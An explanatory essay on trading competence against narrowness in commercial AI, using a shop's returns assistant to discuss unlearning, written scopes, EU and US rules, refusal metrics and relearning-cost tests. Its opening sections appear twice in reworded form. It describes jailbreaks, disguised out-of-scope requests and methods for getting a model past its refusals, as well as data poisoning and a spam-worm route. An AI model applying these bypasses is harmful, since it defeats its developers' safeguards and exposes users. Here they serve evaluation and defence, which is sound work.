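# The trade-off between competence and narrowness in AI systems built for commercial tasks

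## What makes an AI system narrow, and why that may make it easier to control

A shop that wants an AI system to handle returns will usually start from a general model, which can do many unrelated tasks because it was trained on broad data, rather than build a system from scratch. Suppose the shop gives the model a page of instructions about its returns policy, connects it to the order records and puts it on the shop's website. The assistant handles returns well, but it also writes Python for customers, and when someone returns a heating pad because their shoulder still hurts, it offers a diagnosis. The shop never asked for these abilities or tested them, but it may be held responsible for what the assistant does with them.

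The shop wanted a narrow system, meaning an AI system whose abilities, behaviour or permissions stay within one task or domain. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and it is separate from quality. Task competence is how well the system handles requests within its scope, which is the written statement of which requests and actions belong to the job it was built for. The shop's assistant is competent but hardly narrow. An assistant that could only recognise the sentence "I want to return this" would be extremely narrow and close to useless. Between those extremes, making a system narrower tends to reduce its competence, for instance through wrongful refusals, where it declines an in-scope request such as a question about returning an unopened box of painkillers. A system's trade-off curve is the set of versions that cannot gain competence or narrowness without losing some of the other.

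Suppose the shop now wants the assistant to stop writing and running Python. It can aim for a capability limit, where the model lacks the knowledge or skill to program, either because it never learnt or because someone removed what it had learnt. It can settle for a behaviour limit, where the model can program but refuses to. Or it can impose an access limit, where something outside the model's own choices restricts the tools, data or internal computation it can use. For example, if the shop's software connects the assistant only to the order records, the assistant may still write a program in the chat window, but it has nowhere to run it.

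Limits on a model's capability, behaviour and access can look much the same to a well-meaning customer, but they fail in different ways. Rewording a request cannot get round a genuine capability limit; someone has to train the model further. The amount of training needed, known as the relearning cost, also helps show whether the ability was gone or only hidden. A behaviour limit is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what its developer meant it to decline. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities drafted by a committee of eight researchers and discussed by more than 100 conference participants, observed that such attacks still routinely succeeded against modern systems. An access limit holds whatever the model outputs, provided the surrounding software has no security flaws, but it does little to prevent harm from the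 text itself, such as bad medical advice.

### The main ways of changing a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does well at a task such as predicting text. Five procedures for setting or changing those weights come up often in work on narrowness.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually takes the most data and computing power. The model forms its core knowledge during this stage, often from a large part of the public web, so a developer can narrow the model by leaving material out of the pretraining data.

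Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on examples chosen for a particular job, such as well-handled customer conversations about returns. It makes a model better at that job but may leave its other abilities unchanged.

Pruning deletes weights, or whole groups of them, that contribute little to the task the developer cares about.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Companies mostly use it to save money, but in 2015 Eric Drexler proposed using it for safety, so that the smaller model would contain only what a task requires.

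Unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. The knowledge to remove is called the forget domain, and the knowledge to keep is called the retain domain. This is difficult because the two domains may share weights.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Breadth is only one of the things that make an AI system hard to control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separated three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argued against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as the combination of all three at or above the level of the best humans. The division is useful even to readers who disagree with him about AGI, because it separates how much a system can do from how well it does it. A company that wants a narrow product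 is betting that it can reduce generality without losing much competence.

The *Singapore Consensus* adopted the scheme and added examples. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is highly intelligent within that one domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. Both are easy to control. A hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would have both high autonomy and high intelligence, but the *Singapore Consensus* rates its risk of escaping human control as negligible because it can only drive.

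That verdict covers only loss of control; a car that drives better than any human can still run someone over. Aguirre was more cautious about this kind of case. In *Engineering the future*, the web version of the ninth chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, he describes the least problematic systems as those with just one of the properties, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general), or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (capable). Systems that combine two have wider uses, but he considers them riskier and expects that managing them will take major effort. The returns assistant joins this group as soon as the shop lets it issue refunds without asking anyone, because it is then autonomous as well as general.

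Each property suggests a way to make a system safer, and the 2025 document listed all of them as research directions: building systems with little agency, narrowing their range through unlearning or distillation into one domain, and capping their intelligence. The 2026 edition kept this plan and reported some progress in reducing particular hazardous capabilities, but described the methods as "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". If a method is unreliable, the ability a company removed may come back. If it is uncompetitive, a rival that doesn't use it can sell a better product. According to the 2026 edition, current unlearning algorithms do make models safer, but they also prevent some legitimate uses of the removed knowledge, and making the removal robust remained a persistent problem.

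Many requests that people send to AI systems are for simple facts, summaries or brainstorming, and the most capable model available is very often more capable than the task requires. Developers can therefore remove some of the surplus ability without users missing it. It is harder to know how much they can remove, because a narrow skill may depend on broad training.

### Reasons to expect easier control, and where they run out

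The simplest reason a narrow AI system may be easier to control is that it cannot misuse an ability it lacks, and nobody can trick it into doing so. Aguirre made the same point in terms of predictability. He distinguished the range of domains a system applies to, the kinds of things it does there, and its actual outputs. For a top chess program, only the outputs are unpredictable. No human can foresee its moves (anyone who could would be able to beat it), but it does nothing except play chess. With a general model, all three can be surprising. GPT-4 was trained to produce accurate text, but it gained many abilities its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Part of this is true by definition, as Aguirre was aware, because he treated predictable range and behaviour as another way of describing narrow AI. The observation therefore cannot show that a given product is narrow, but developers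 can use it to decide what to check.

Breadth may also make an AI system easier to attack. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) traces this to how developers obtain breadth. Developers train on enormous and varied web crawls, where sensitive or malicious material is hard to spot. They also use very many weights, which weakens the standard defence of discarding outliers to remove planted training data. In a space with that many dimensions, legitimate data points lie so far apart that a planted one need not stand out. Finally, developers let the model accept very long inputs, which gives an attacker more room to steer it. These arguments concern size and data more than the number of tasks, and even a recommendation system that does only one thing may have trillions of weights. By this reasoning, a business gains security from a narrow system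 if it ends up with a smaller model and cleaner data, but hardly any if it just calls its original large model narrow.

Narrowing a system never removes the ability its job requires, and sometimes that ability is the dangerous one. The standard examples come from policing. Facial recognition, recidivism prediction and predictive crime mapping are each built for one limited task, and each has raised public concern. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues strongly for narrow tools but accepts that, given this record, narrowness can't guarantee safety. Automation can also spread a single flaw to many people at once. An assistant that only handles returns could wrongly turn down every customer whose parcel came through one courier. *Keep The Future Human*, which compares a narrow tool to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, acknowledges that narrow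 systems may also have weak spots in unusual cases because they are narrow.

A better argument, to my mind the best one for a commercial developer, is about testing.

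## What makes an AI system narrow, and why that may make it easier to control

A shop that wants an AI system to handle returns will usually start with a general model, which can do many unrelated tasks because it was trained on broad data. Suppose the shop writes a page of instructions about its returns policy, connects the model to its order records and puts the resulting assistant on its website. The assistant handles returns well, but customers find that it will also write Python for them, and that it offers a diagnosis when someone returns a heating pad because their shoulder still hurts. The shop never asked for these abilities or tested them, but it may be responsible for what the assistant does with them.

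The shop wanted a narrow system, meaning an AI system whose abilities, behaviour or permissions stay within one task or domain. Narrowness is a matter of degree and is separate from quality. Task competence is how well a system handles requests within its scope, which is the written statement of the requests and actions that belong to its job. The shop's assistant is competent but hardly narrow. An assistant that recognises only the sentence "I want to return this" would be extremely narrow and close to useless. Between these extremes, making a system narrower tends to reduce its competence, for instance by causing wrongful refusals, where it declines an in-scope request such as a question about returning an unopened box of painkillers. A system's trade-off curve consists of the versions that can't gain competence without losing narrowness, or gain narrowness without losing competence.

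Suppose the shop now wants the assistant to stop writing and running Python. It can aim for a capability limit, where the model lacks the knowledge or skill, either because it never learnt to program or because someone removed that ability. It can settle for a behaviour limit, where the model still has the skill but does not use it. Or it can impose an access limit, which restricts the tools, data or internal computation the model can use, regardless of the model's own choices. For example, if the shop's software connects the assistant only to the order records, the assistant may still write a program in the chat window, but it cannot run it.

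These arrangements can look much the same to a well-meaning customer, but they fail in different ways. Rewording a request cannot get round a genuine capability limit; someone has to train the model further. The amount of training this takes, called the relearning cost, helps show whether the ability was gone or only hidden. A behaviour limit is open to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what its developer meant it to decline. Such attacks still routinely succeeded against modern systems, according to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities that eight researchers drafted and more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries discussed. An access limit holds whatever the model outputs, provided that the surrounding software has no security flaws, but it does little to prevent harm from text alone, such as bad medical advice.

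### The main ways of changing a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does well at a task such as predicting text. The first stage, pretraining, usually takes the most data and computing power. The model forms its core knowledge during this stage, often from text gathered across the web, so a developer can narrow the model by leaving material out of the training text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples that suit a purpose, such as well-handled customer conversations about returns. It makes the model better at the chosen job but may leave its other abilities unchanged.

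Pruning deletes weights, or whole groups of them, that contribute little to the task the developer cares about. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Companies mostly use it to save money, but in 2015 Eric Drexler proposed using it for safety, so that the smaller model would contain only what a task requires. Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge (the forget domain) from a trained model while preserving the knowledge the developer wants to keep (the retain domain). This is difficult because both may depend on the same weights.

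### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Breadth is only one of the things that make an AI system hard to control. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) separates three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth of scope and adaptability; and intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks. The essay argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the combination of all three at or above the level of the best humans. The division is useful even to readers who don't share Aguirre's view of AGI, because it separates the range of things a system can do from how well it does them. A company that wants a narrow product is betting that it can reduce generality without losing much competence.

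The *Singapore Consensus* adopts the scheme and adds examples. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is highly intelligent in that domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. Both are easy to control. A hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would have high autonomy and intelligence, but the paper describes its risk of escaping human control as negligible because its generality is low.

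That verdict is only about loss of control. A car that drives better than any human can still run someone over. Aguirre is more cautious about such combinations. *Engineering the future*, the web version of the ninth chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, describes systems with just one of the properties as the least problematic: an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general), or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (capable). Systems that combine two have wider uses, but Aguirre considers them riskier and expects that managing them will take major effort. The returns assistant moves toward this riskier group once the shop lets it issue refunds without approval, because it is already general and gains some autonomy.

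Each property suggests a way of making a system safer, and the 2025 document listed all of them as research directions: build systems with little agency, narrow their range through unlearning or distillation into one domain, or cap their intelligence. The 2026 edition kept this plan and reported some progress in reducing particular hazardous capabilities, but said that the methods are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". For a company, this means that a removed ability may come back, or that a rival that didn't use these methods may sell a better product. According to the 2026 edition, current unlearning algorithms do make models safer, but they also prevent some legitimate uses of the removed knowledge, and making the removal robust remained a problem.

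Many requests that people send to AI systems are simple questions of fact, summaries or brainstorming, and the most capable model is very often more than the task needs. Some of the surplus ability can therefore be removed without users noticing. It is harder to say how much, because a narrow skill may depend on broad training.

### Reasons to expect easier control, and where they run out

The simplest reason a narrow system may be easier to control is that it cannot misuse an ability it lacks, and nobody can trick it into doing so. Aguirre makes a related point about predictability. He distinguishes the range of domains a system applies to, the kinds of things it does there, and its actual outputs. With a top chess program, only the outputs are unpredictable. No human can foresee its moves (anyone who could would be able to beat it), but it generally does nothing except play chess. All three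 can be unpredictable in a general model. GPT-4 was trained to produce accurate text, but it also gained many abilities its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Part of this is true by definition, as Aguirre is aware, because he treats predictable range and behaviour as another way of describing narrow AI. The observation therefore cannot show that a given product is narrow, but developers can use it to decide what to check.

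Breadth may also make a system easier to attack. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, attribute this to how developers build broad systems. Developers train them on enormous and varied web crawls, where sensitive or malicious material is hard to spot. They also use very many weights, which makes the standard defence against planted training data, discarding outliers, work badly: in a space with that many dimensions, honest data points lie so far apart that a planted one need not stand out. Finally, they let the model accept very long inputs, which gives an attacker more room to steer it. These arguments concern size and data more than the number of tasks, and a system with only one task, such as recommendation, may still have trillions of weights. A business that narrows its system therefore benefits if it ends up with a smaller model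 and cleaner data, but gets hardly any benefit from just labelling its existing large model as narrow.

Narrowing a system never removes the ability its job requires, and sometimes that ability is the dangerous one. Well-known examples from policing include facial recognition, recidivism prediction and predictive crime mapping, which are each confined to one task and often came to public attention because of concerns about them. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue strongly for narrow tools but accept that the record in criminal justice shows narrowness does not guarantee safety. Automation can also spread one flaw to many people at once. A returns-only assistant, for example, could wrongly reject every customer whose parcel came through a particular courier. A chapter of *Keep The Future Human* compares a narrow tool to a chainsaw,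 as opposed to a pet tiger, but acknowledges that narrow systems may fail in unusual cases because they are narrow.

The argument from testing is stronger for a company, because it does not depend on the system being harmless. To build a narrow tool in the traditional way, as Relins and Birks describe it, developers have to fix the task in advance and collect labelled examples of correct output. Training then reduces the gap between the tool's output and those labels, so developers can calculate an error rate in the course of building the tool. They can break that rate down by ethnicity, age or any other characteristic to see whom the errors affect, and vary the inputs to find which ones drive a prediction. Since the output is a score or a category, they can also say where the machine's part ends and a person's responsibility begins. None of this requires any special concern for safety. Building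 a tool this way also takes money, data and specialist skill, which keeps the number of deployed systems low enough for auditors to keep up.

A general model lets the shop skip all of that, since each new application needs only a prompt. But the shop loses a settled standard of correctness. Advice can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it leaves out. Even for program code, which can be tested automatically, Relins and Birks cite work that found that outputs that passed the tests were often still unfit for use.

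Their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and its argument is conceptual, with no measurements of its own. It also treats two differences as one. The older police tools differ from general models both in the number of tasks they do (one rather than many) and in their output (a number or a category rather than prose). A returns assistant that stays on its subject but writes free text falls between them. The shop can score its decisions (refund, refuse, pass to a human) against a file of correct ones, but it can score the accompanying messages much less neatly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that some tasks are hard to specify even when they sound like a single task, such as drafting emails or translating. They report a conjecture that a formal specification for many tasks would take more than a million lines of code. For others, such as content moderation, people disagree about what the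 specification should be. Their remedy, taken from law, is to specify who decides and by what procedure when nobody can specify the right answer.

Narrow components are also easier to verify, which in engineering means giving reasons or guarantees that a thing meets its specification. Engineers can test each one separately and sometimes prove it correct. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point to SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It does one job, so researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and virtually all complex modern software relies on it. The example makes AI look somewhat easier to verify than it is, because SHA-256 has an exact specification, whereas a neural network learns its job from data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that learning systems are not well suited to this kind of proof. Keep The Future Human requires a guarantee to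 give the probability of an event and a reason to believe that number, and acknowledges that formal proof can so far meet this standard only for quite short programs and simple properties. A developer might prove that the software around the returns assistant never pays out more than the price of the order, but would still have to rely on testing for the model inside it. Verifying each component also doesn't verify the whole system, since a network of narrow services can do broad work.

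The remaining reason is that a narrow system's access is easier to restrict. A company that knows what a component is for can work out the least access it needs and grant only that, a rule security engineers call least privilege. Nobody can work this out for an assistant that might do anything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a model answering requests should typically have no access to the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard. If the model then turns out to be faulty, or someone hijacks it, its permissions limit the damage. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a component with few permissions can still be very dangerous if other software, or people, act on its output unchecked. For example, if a program automatically sends a language model's text as email replies, an attacker can use the model to spread a spam worm, even if the model only has permission to write text.

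### A narrow product on a general model

These two arguments for narrow systems define narrowness differently, so the returns assistant could be narrow under one definition and general under the other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if external users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. A system with complicated internals can still be narrow by this definition, just as a firm with its own accountants and recruiters may sell a single service. Relins and Birks classify a system by its underlying model, so one built on a general model is general "however narrow its packaged task appears". If a general model performs even one step in a longer process, such as extracting the order number and complaint from a customer's letter, they would treat the whole process as general when assessing its safety.

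Suppose the shop replaces its chat window with a form. The customer enters an order number and picks a reason from a list, and the assistant answers "approved" or "refused". On the outside view, the assistant has become a specialised system. On the other view, it has not changed. The form does limit access, since customers can no longer ask for Python or a diagnosis. But any biases the model absorbed in training can still affect which refunds it approves. This worries Relins and Birks, who hold that a model carries such dispositions into every product. Their rule is less helpful when the model itself has changed, for example after someone has pruned away most of its unrelated abilities. The outside view also has a weak point, because a chat window is a single function even though people can ask for anything through it. Its proponents partly acknowledge this when they call their definition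 not fully rigorous.

Relins and Birks recommend a purpose-built narrow tool wherever a viable one is available, but they expect that in many cases none will be, because the data do not exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high. A shop without such a tool will probably end up with a specialist model, which is a model trained or adapted to do well in one domain, whether or not it has lost its other abilities. For example, a general model fine-tuned on ten thousand conversations about returns is a specialist, but it may still write Python as well as it did before, and the shop will not know unless it tests for this.

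## Writing down the task's scope and testing against it

A shop can't test whether its returns assistant keeps to its job until someone has written down what the job is. "Handles returns" is too vague because it leaves open, for example, whether the assistant may recommend a replacement, so two people reading the same conversation could disagree about whether it had strayed. Writing a usable scope takes longer, but most of the work needs no technical knowledge, and the staff who already deal with returns are the best people to do it.

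### Writing the scope

The shop can begin with a few hundred past messages from customers and sort them into requests the assistant should accept, requests it should reject, and doubtful ones that staff disagree about. Few customers ever asked the returns desk for Python, so the shop also has to add requests of the kind people send to general chatbots. For every doubtful request, someone with authority then writes a ruling on what the assistant should do. Part of the finished list might look like this:

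| Request | Decision | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Return shoes worn once outdoors | Accept | Check the order and apply the returns policy |
| Return an unopened box of painkillers | Accept | Apply the policy for medicines |
| Exchange a jumper for something more flattering | Doubtful | Offer other sizes and colours of the same jumper, but no further recommendations |
| Report that a heating pad burnt the customer | Doubtful | Log the fault and pass the customer to staff, without assessing the injury |
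| Ask whether a swollen power bank is safe to post | Doubtful | Tell the customer not to post it and pass them to staff |
| Explain why a shoulder still hurts | Reject | Decline and suggest a doctor or pharmacist |
| Write a Python script | Reject | Decline and offer help with a return |

The power bank example shows why topic alone isn't enough to define the scope. A power bank is a portable battery, and a swollen one can catch fire. Suppose the shop tells the assistant to discuss only returns. If the assistant treats the question as one about battery safety, it declines, and the customer may post the battery anyway. If it treats the question as a return, it may approve it and issue a postage label. Either reply follows the shop's rule but could lead to a dangerous battery being posted. The ruling avoids this by fixing the answer beforehand. Someone who knows the carrier's rules should write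 it, so that the assistant doesn't have to improvise advice about batteries.

Next, the shop should list the supporting skills the job needs, meaning abilities the assistant has to use but doesn't offer as a service. It has to count the days between two dates to apply a 30-day limit, and do arithmetic to refund one item from a discounted bundle. It has to read misspelt messages, perhaps in several languages. It must also know enough about batteries and burns to recognise that a message describes a danger. Without this list, a developer who later removes the model's medical knowledge could make the assistant worse at handling returns, and the shop might learn of it only from complaints. Listing a skill doesn't make it part of the service, so the assistant should still decline to help with a child's maths homework even though it does the sums for refunds.

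Permitted actions need a separate list from permitted topics. A topic rule that allows questions about returns would let a customer ask when their neighbour's refund will arrive, but the assistant must not open the neighbour's order. The shop might allow the assistant to look up the logged-in customer's orders, create return labels, and refund up to €50 but never more than the customer paid. Larger refunds would need staff approval, and the assistant could not change a delivery address, run code or send email. Separating the lists also helps because the shop's software can enforce most action rules as access limits, whereas a topic rule usually depends on a model's judgement.

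For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote similar descriptions for 21 assistants. Each description gave a main role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, a safe reply for anything out of scope, and examples of good answers and refusals. The forbidden lists included both topics and actions, such as processing transactions. The researchers kept an in-scope test question only if all three annotators agreed that it was in scope. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it removes the doubtful requests, which a shop most needs to test. The shop should keep the requests its staff disagreed about and test the assistant against the rulings on them.

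### Scope in law and engineering

Product regulators already make companies state what a product is for, and their rules show how much a written scope can determine for a language model. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose, so assessing performance in this sense requires knowing the scope first.

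The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, by contrast, depends on whether the model can do many different tasks well, however its supplier markets it. Selling a general model as a returns model therefore wouldn't change its status. A complete system counts as general-purpose if it is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. By that definition, an assistant that writes Python for anyone who asks looks like a general-purpose system, while one that takes a form and answers only "approved" or "refused" probably isn't.

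A system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, call on providers to leave no ambiguity about a system's scope. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes that use.

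Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment and the assessment of creditworthiness among the high-risk areas. A supplier that advertised its returns assistant as suitable for any business decision could therefore have a high-risk system, even if every buyer used it only for returns. A shop that bought an ordinary returns assistant and then used it to decide who may pay in instalments could take on the provider's duties.

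These rules give companies a good reason to describe their products consistently, but they do little to narrow the model. A provider can write a precise description of a returns assistant without removing any of its other abilities. The Act partly addresses this by also covering reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

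EU law now goes further for one kind of output. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from supplying systems intended to generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with an innocent purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the data, training the model to refuse and restricting its use, so a provider may need to check capability, behaviour and access as well as its own documents.

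American rules for medical devices rely less on the company's description. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a device's labelling. Their advertising, the device's design or the circumstances of its distribution can show that intent. Those circumstances include their knowledge that people use the device for something the label doesn't mention, though that knowledge is not enough by itself when health care providers use an authorised device in an unapproved way. Under the eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, the directions must also let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes, and they may be inadequate if they omit or misstate any of those purposes.

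A returns assistant is not a medical device, but a company's conduct can still reveal what it intends the assistant to do, because the company can read the conversations. If a shop's records show customers getting diagnoses every day and the shop changes nothing, a notice saying "returns only" is weak evidence of what the assistant is for. Design is less useful as evidence of intent here than it is for medical devices. The shape of a syringe limits what its maker could plausibly have intended, whereas a general model's design suits thousands of uses and so reveals little about which one a company had in mind.

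Engineers of self-driving vehicles express scope as an operational design domain (ODD). The BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to operate, such as particular weather, places, times of day or types of road. NIST, the US standards agency, says industry and government broadly accept the ODD as a way for manufacturers to express what they designed a vehicle to do. An international standard, summarised in iTeh's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, requires manufacturers to describe these conditions using a hierarchy of categories. It treats the ODD of a level 5 system, the most automated kind, as unlimited because the vehicle can operate everywhere. General models resemble level 5 systems in that they have "no defined operational scope", as Relins and Birks put it, but nobody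 has shown that they work well everywhere.

An ODD, unlike a list of topics, imposes duties on developers. Under University of York guidance, they have to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If they can't, they may need to restrict the conditions further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lists driving at the boundaries of the ODD separately from normal traffic, emergencies and failures.

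The shop can copy much of this. It can write test requests that fall just inside and just outside the scope, check that the assistant hands over to staff when it should, and remove electrical goods from the scope if the assistant keeps mishandling them. But leaving the scope is harder to detect for a chatbot than for a car. A car can measure rain and speed with instruments, whereas deciding whether a message is about returns requires judging its meaning, and a customer can word the message to mislead whatever makes that judgement. Refusing is not always safe either, as the swollen power bank shows.

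### Measuring competence and refusals

Once the shop has a written scope, it can turn it into measurements. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, give a formal version. Let f(x) be the model's reply to a request x. A function g equals 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't, and a function h scores from 0 to 1 how well the reply does the task. Three measures follow from these functions:

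- Task competence is the average of h(x, f(x)) over accepted requests.
- The wrongful refusal rate is the average of g(f(x)) over accepted requests.
- The out-of-scope answer rate is 1 minus the average of g(f(x)) over rejected requests.

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 400 accepted requests and 300 rejected ones. The assistant decides 368 of the accepted requests correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 12. If each correct decision scores 1 and anything else scores 0, its task competence is 92%. Its wrongful refusal rate is 3%. It answers none of the 300 rejected requests, so its out-of-scope answer rate is 0%. The shop should score doubtful requests separately, against the rulings. The right reply about the power bank is neither an ordinary approval nor a refusal, so counting refusals would not show whether the assistant got it right.

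The shop should measure the out-of-scope answer rate on both plain and disguised requests. A customer might ask openly for a Python script, or make the same request look like part of the job by claiming that the returns form won't load until someone fixes the code. One model that Lei and colleagues tested in English refused 99.32% of plain out-of-scope questions but only 28.70% of disguised ones. Yunis and colleagues also distinguish the kinds of out-of-scope request used in training from unfamiliar kinds. If the shop has trained its assistant to refuse poems and Python, it should test it on recipes too.

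Lei and colleagues combine the acceptance rate for in-scope requests and the refusal rate for out-of-scope ones into one number, their harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. A shop should still report the two rates separately, because turning away a customer and writing a poem may harm the business to very different degrees.

Someone also has to decide which replies count as refusals. Yunis and colleagues found that simple methods, such as searching for typical refusal phrases, worked very well in their experiments, while a smaller language model acting as judge did much worse. But a phrase search could count a reply as a refusal when it begins "I can't help with that" and then supplies the script, so staff should also read a sample of the replies.

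### Looking for ability behind the refusals

None of these measures can show that the assistant is unable to write Python. The function g depends only on the reply, and a model that can program may give exactly the same refusal as one that can't. One method Yunis and colleagues tested fine-tunes the model to give a fixed refusal to every out-of-scope request. This teaches the model when to refuse but doesn't require it to lose the skill. A model could therefore refuse every rejected request in a test and still have all its original abilities, so the test would be good evidence of a behaviour limit on those requests but no evidence of a capability limit.

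To find out how much out-of-scope ability remains, the shop has to get past the model's refusals. A tester tries to get the model's best attempt at each exercise, for example by removing the shop's instructions, adding worked examples to the prompt, using known jailbreaks or briefly fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. The tester then scores the attempts by running the code and compares the result with the original general model's score on the same exercises. Suppose the original solves 80 out of 100. If the narrowed model solves 78 once it stops refusing, it has kept almost all of the skill. If it solves 3, either the skill is largely gone or these methods failed to bring it out.

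To find out which, the tester can measure how much training the narrowed model needs to relearn programming. The tester chooses a target in advance, such as solving 72 out of 100 exercises, trains the model until it reaches that target, and records the number of training examples, the number of training steps or the amount of computing power used. The tester then does the same with a similar model that never had the skill. If that model needs 50,000 examples and the narrowed one needs 200, the narrowed model almost certainly kept most of the skill. If the two need similar amounts of training, the developer has much better evidence that it removed the skill.

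Even then, the measured cost is only an upper limit on what someone else would need, since they may have better data or a more efficient training method, so the tester should report which methods they tried. The test also requires access to the model's weights or to a service that can fine-tune it. A shop that rents a model without such access can't run the test and would have to rely on the supplier's results.

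### What a clean test proves

The assistant in the example answered none of the 300 plain out-of-scope requests, but it might still answer one in the future. Let p be its true failure rate, the chance that it answers a request from the same source as the test requests. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a test with no failures would therefore occur less than one time in twenty, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

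For other sample sizes, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. The shop would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends partly on how many out-of-scope requests arrive. If customers send 10,000 a month, the shop will give about 100 answers it didn't want to give. A 1% failure rate also offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

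The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose the shop produced its 300 requests by rewording 30 originals ten times each. If the assistant treats every version of a request alike, the shop has in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 9.5%. Similarly, if developers fix each failure and run the same requests again, a clean result may only show that they have fixed those requests. Yunis and colleagues kept at least 20% of each dataset out of training for testing. The shop likewise needs to test on requests its developers have never seen, and to use a new set after each round of fixes.

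The 1% limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. The 300 requests were all plain, so the shop has to test disguised ones separately. The results don't cover a new product range or an updated version of the underlying model either, so the shop has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the scope or its supplier changes the model. Relins and Birks argue that findings about general models transfer poorly between settings because there is no settled standard of success, whereas a finding about a tool with one fixed task is informative about the same tool elsewhere. A written scope gives the shop such a standard for its own assistant.

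## How much breadth a task needs

The shop's written scope defines what the returns assistant should do, but not how much else a model has to learn to do it well. If a model trained only on returns could be competent, the shop could get a narrow system by choosing its training data, without removing anything afterwards. Companies rarely build language models this way. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observed that the most competent systems in any one field were general ones. The best models at mathematics and programming, for example, also knew about Roman history and home cooking.

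This may only be for convenience, since a developer can sell one general model for many uses. But breadth may also help a model learn the narrow skill, and Michaud and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether it can.

### A skill that networks could not learn alone

The experiment used a puzzle about parity. The parity of a group of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each puzzle is a string of bits in two parts. The control bits show which subtasks are switched on, and the task bits hold the data. Each subtask depends on the task bits at its own few positions.

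Suppose there are nine task bits, 101101011, and three subtasks. Subtask A depends on positions 1, 4 and 8, B on positions 2, 5 and 9, and C on positions 3, 6 and 7.

| Subtasks switched on | Bits that count | Number of ones | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B and C together | all nine | 6 | 0 |

Anyone who already has the answers for A, B and C (1, 1 and 0) can solve the last row by taking the parity of those three numbers and ignoring the nine bits. A neural network doesn't start with this shortcut, because it is trained only on strings and correct answers, with nothing to indicate which positions matter.

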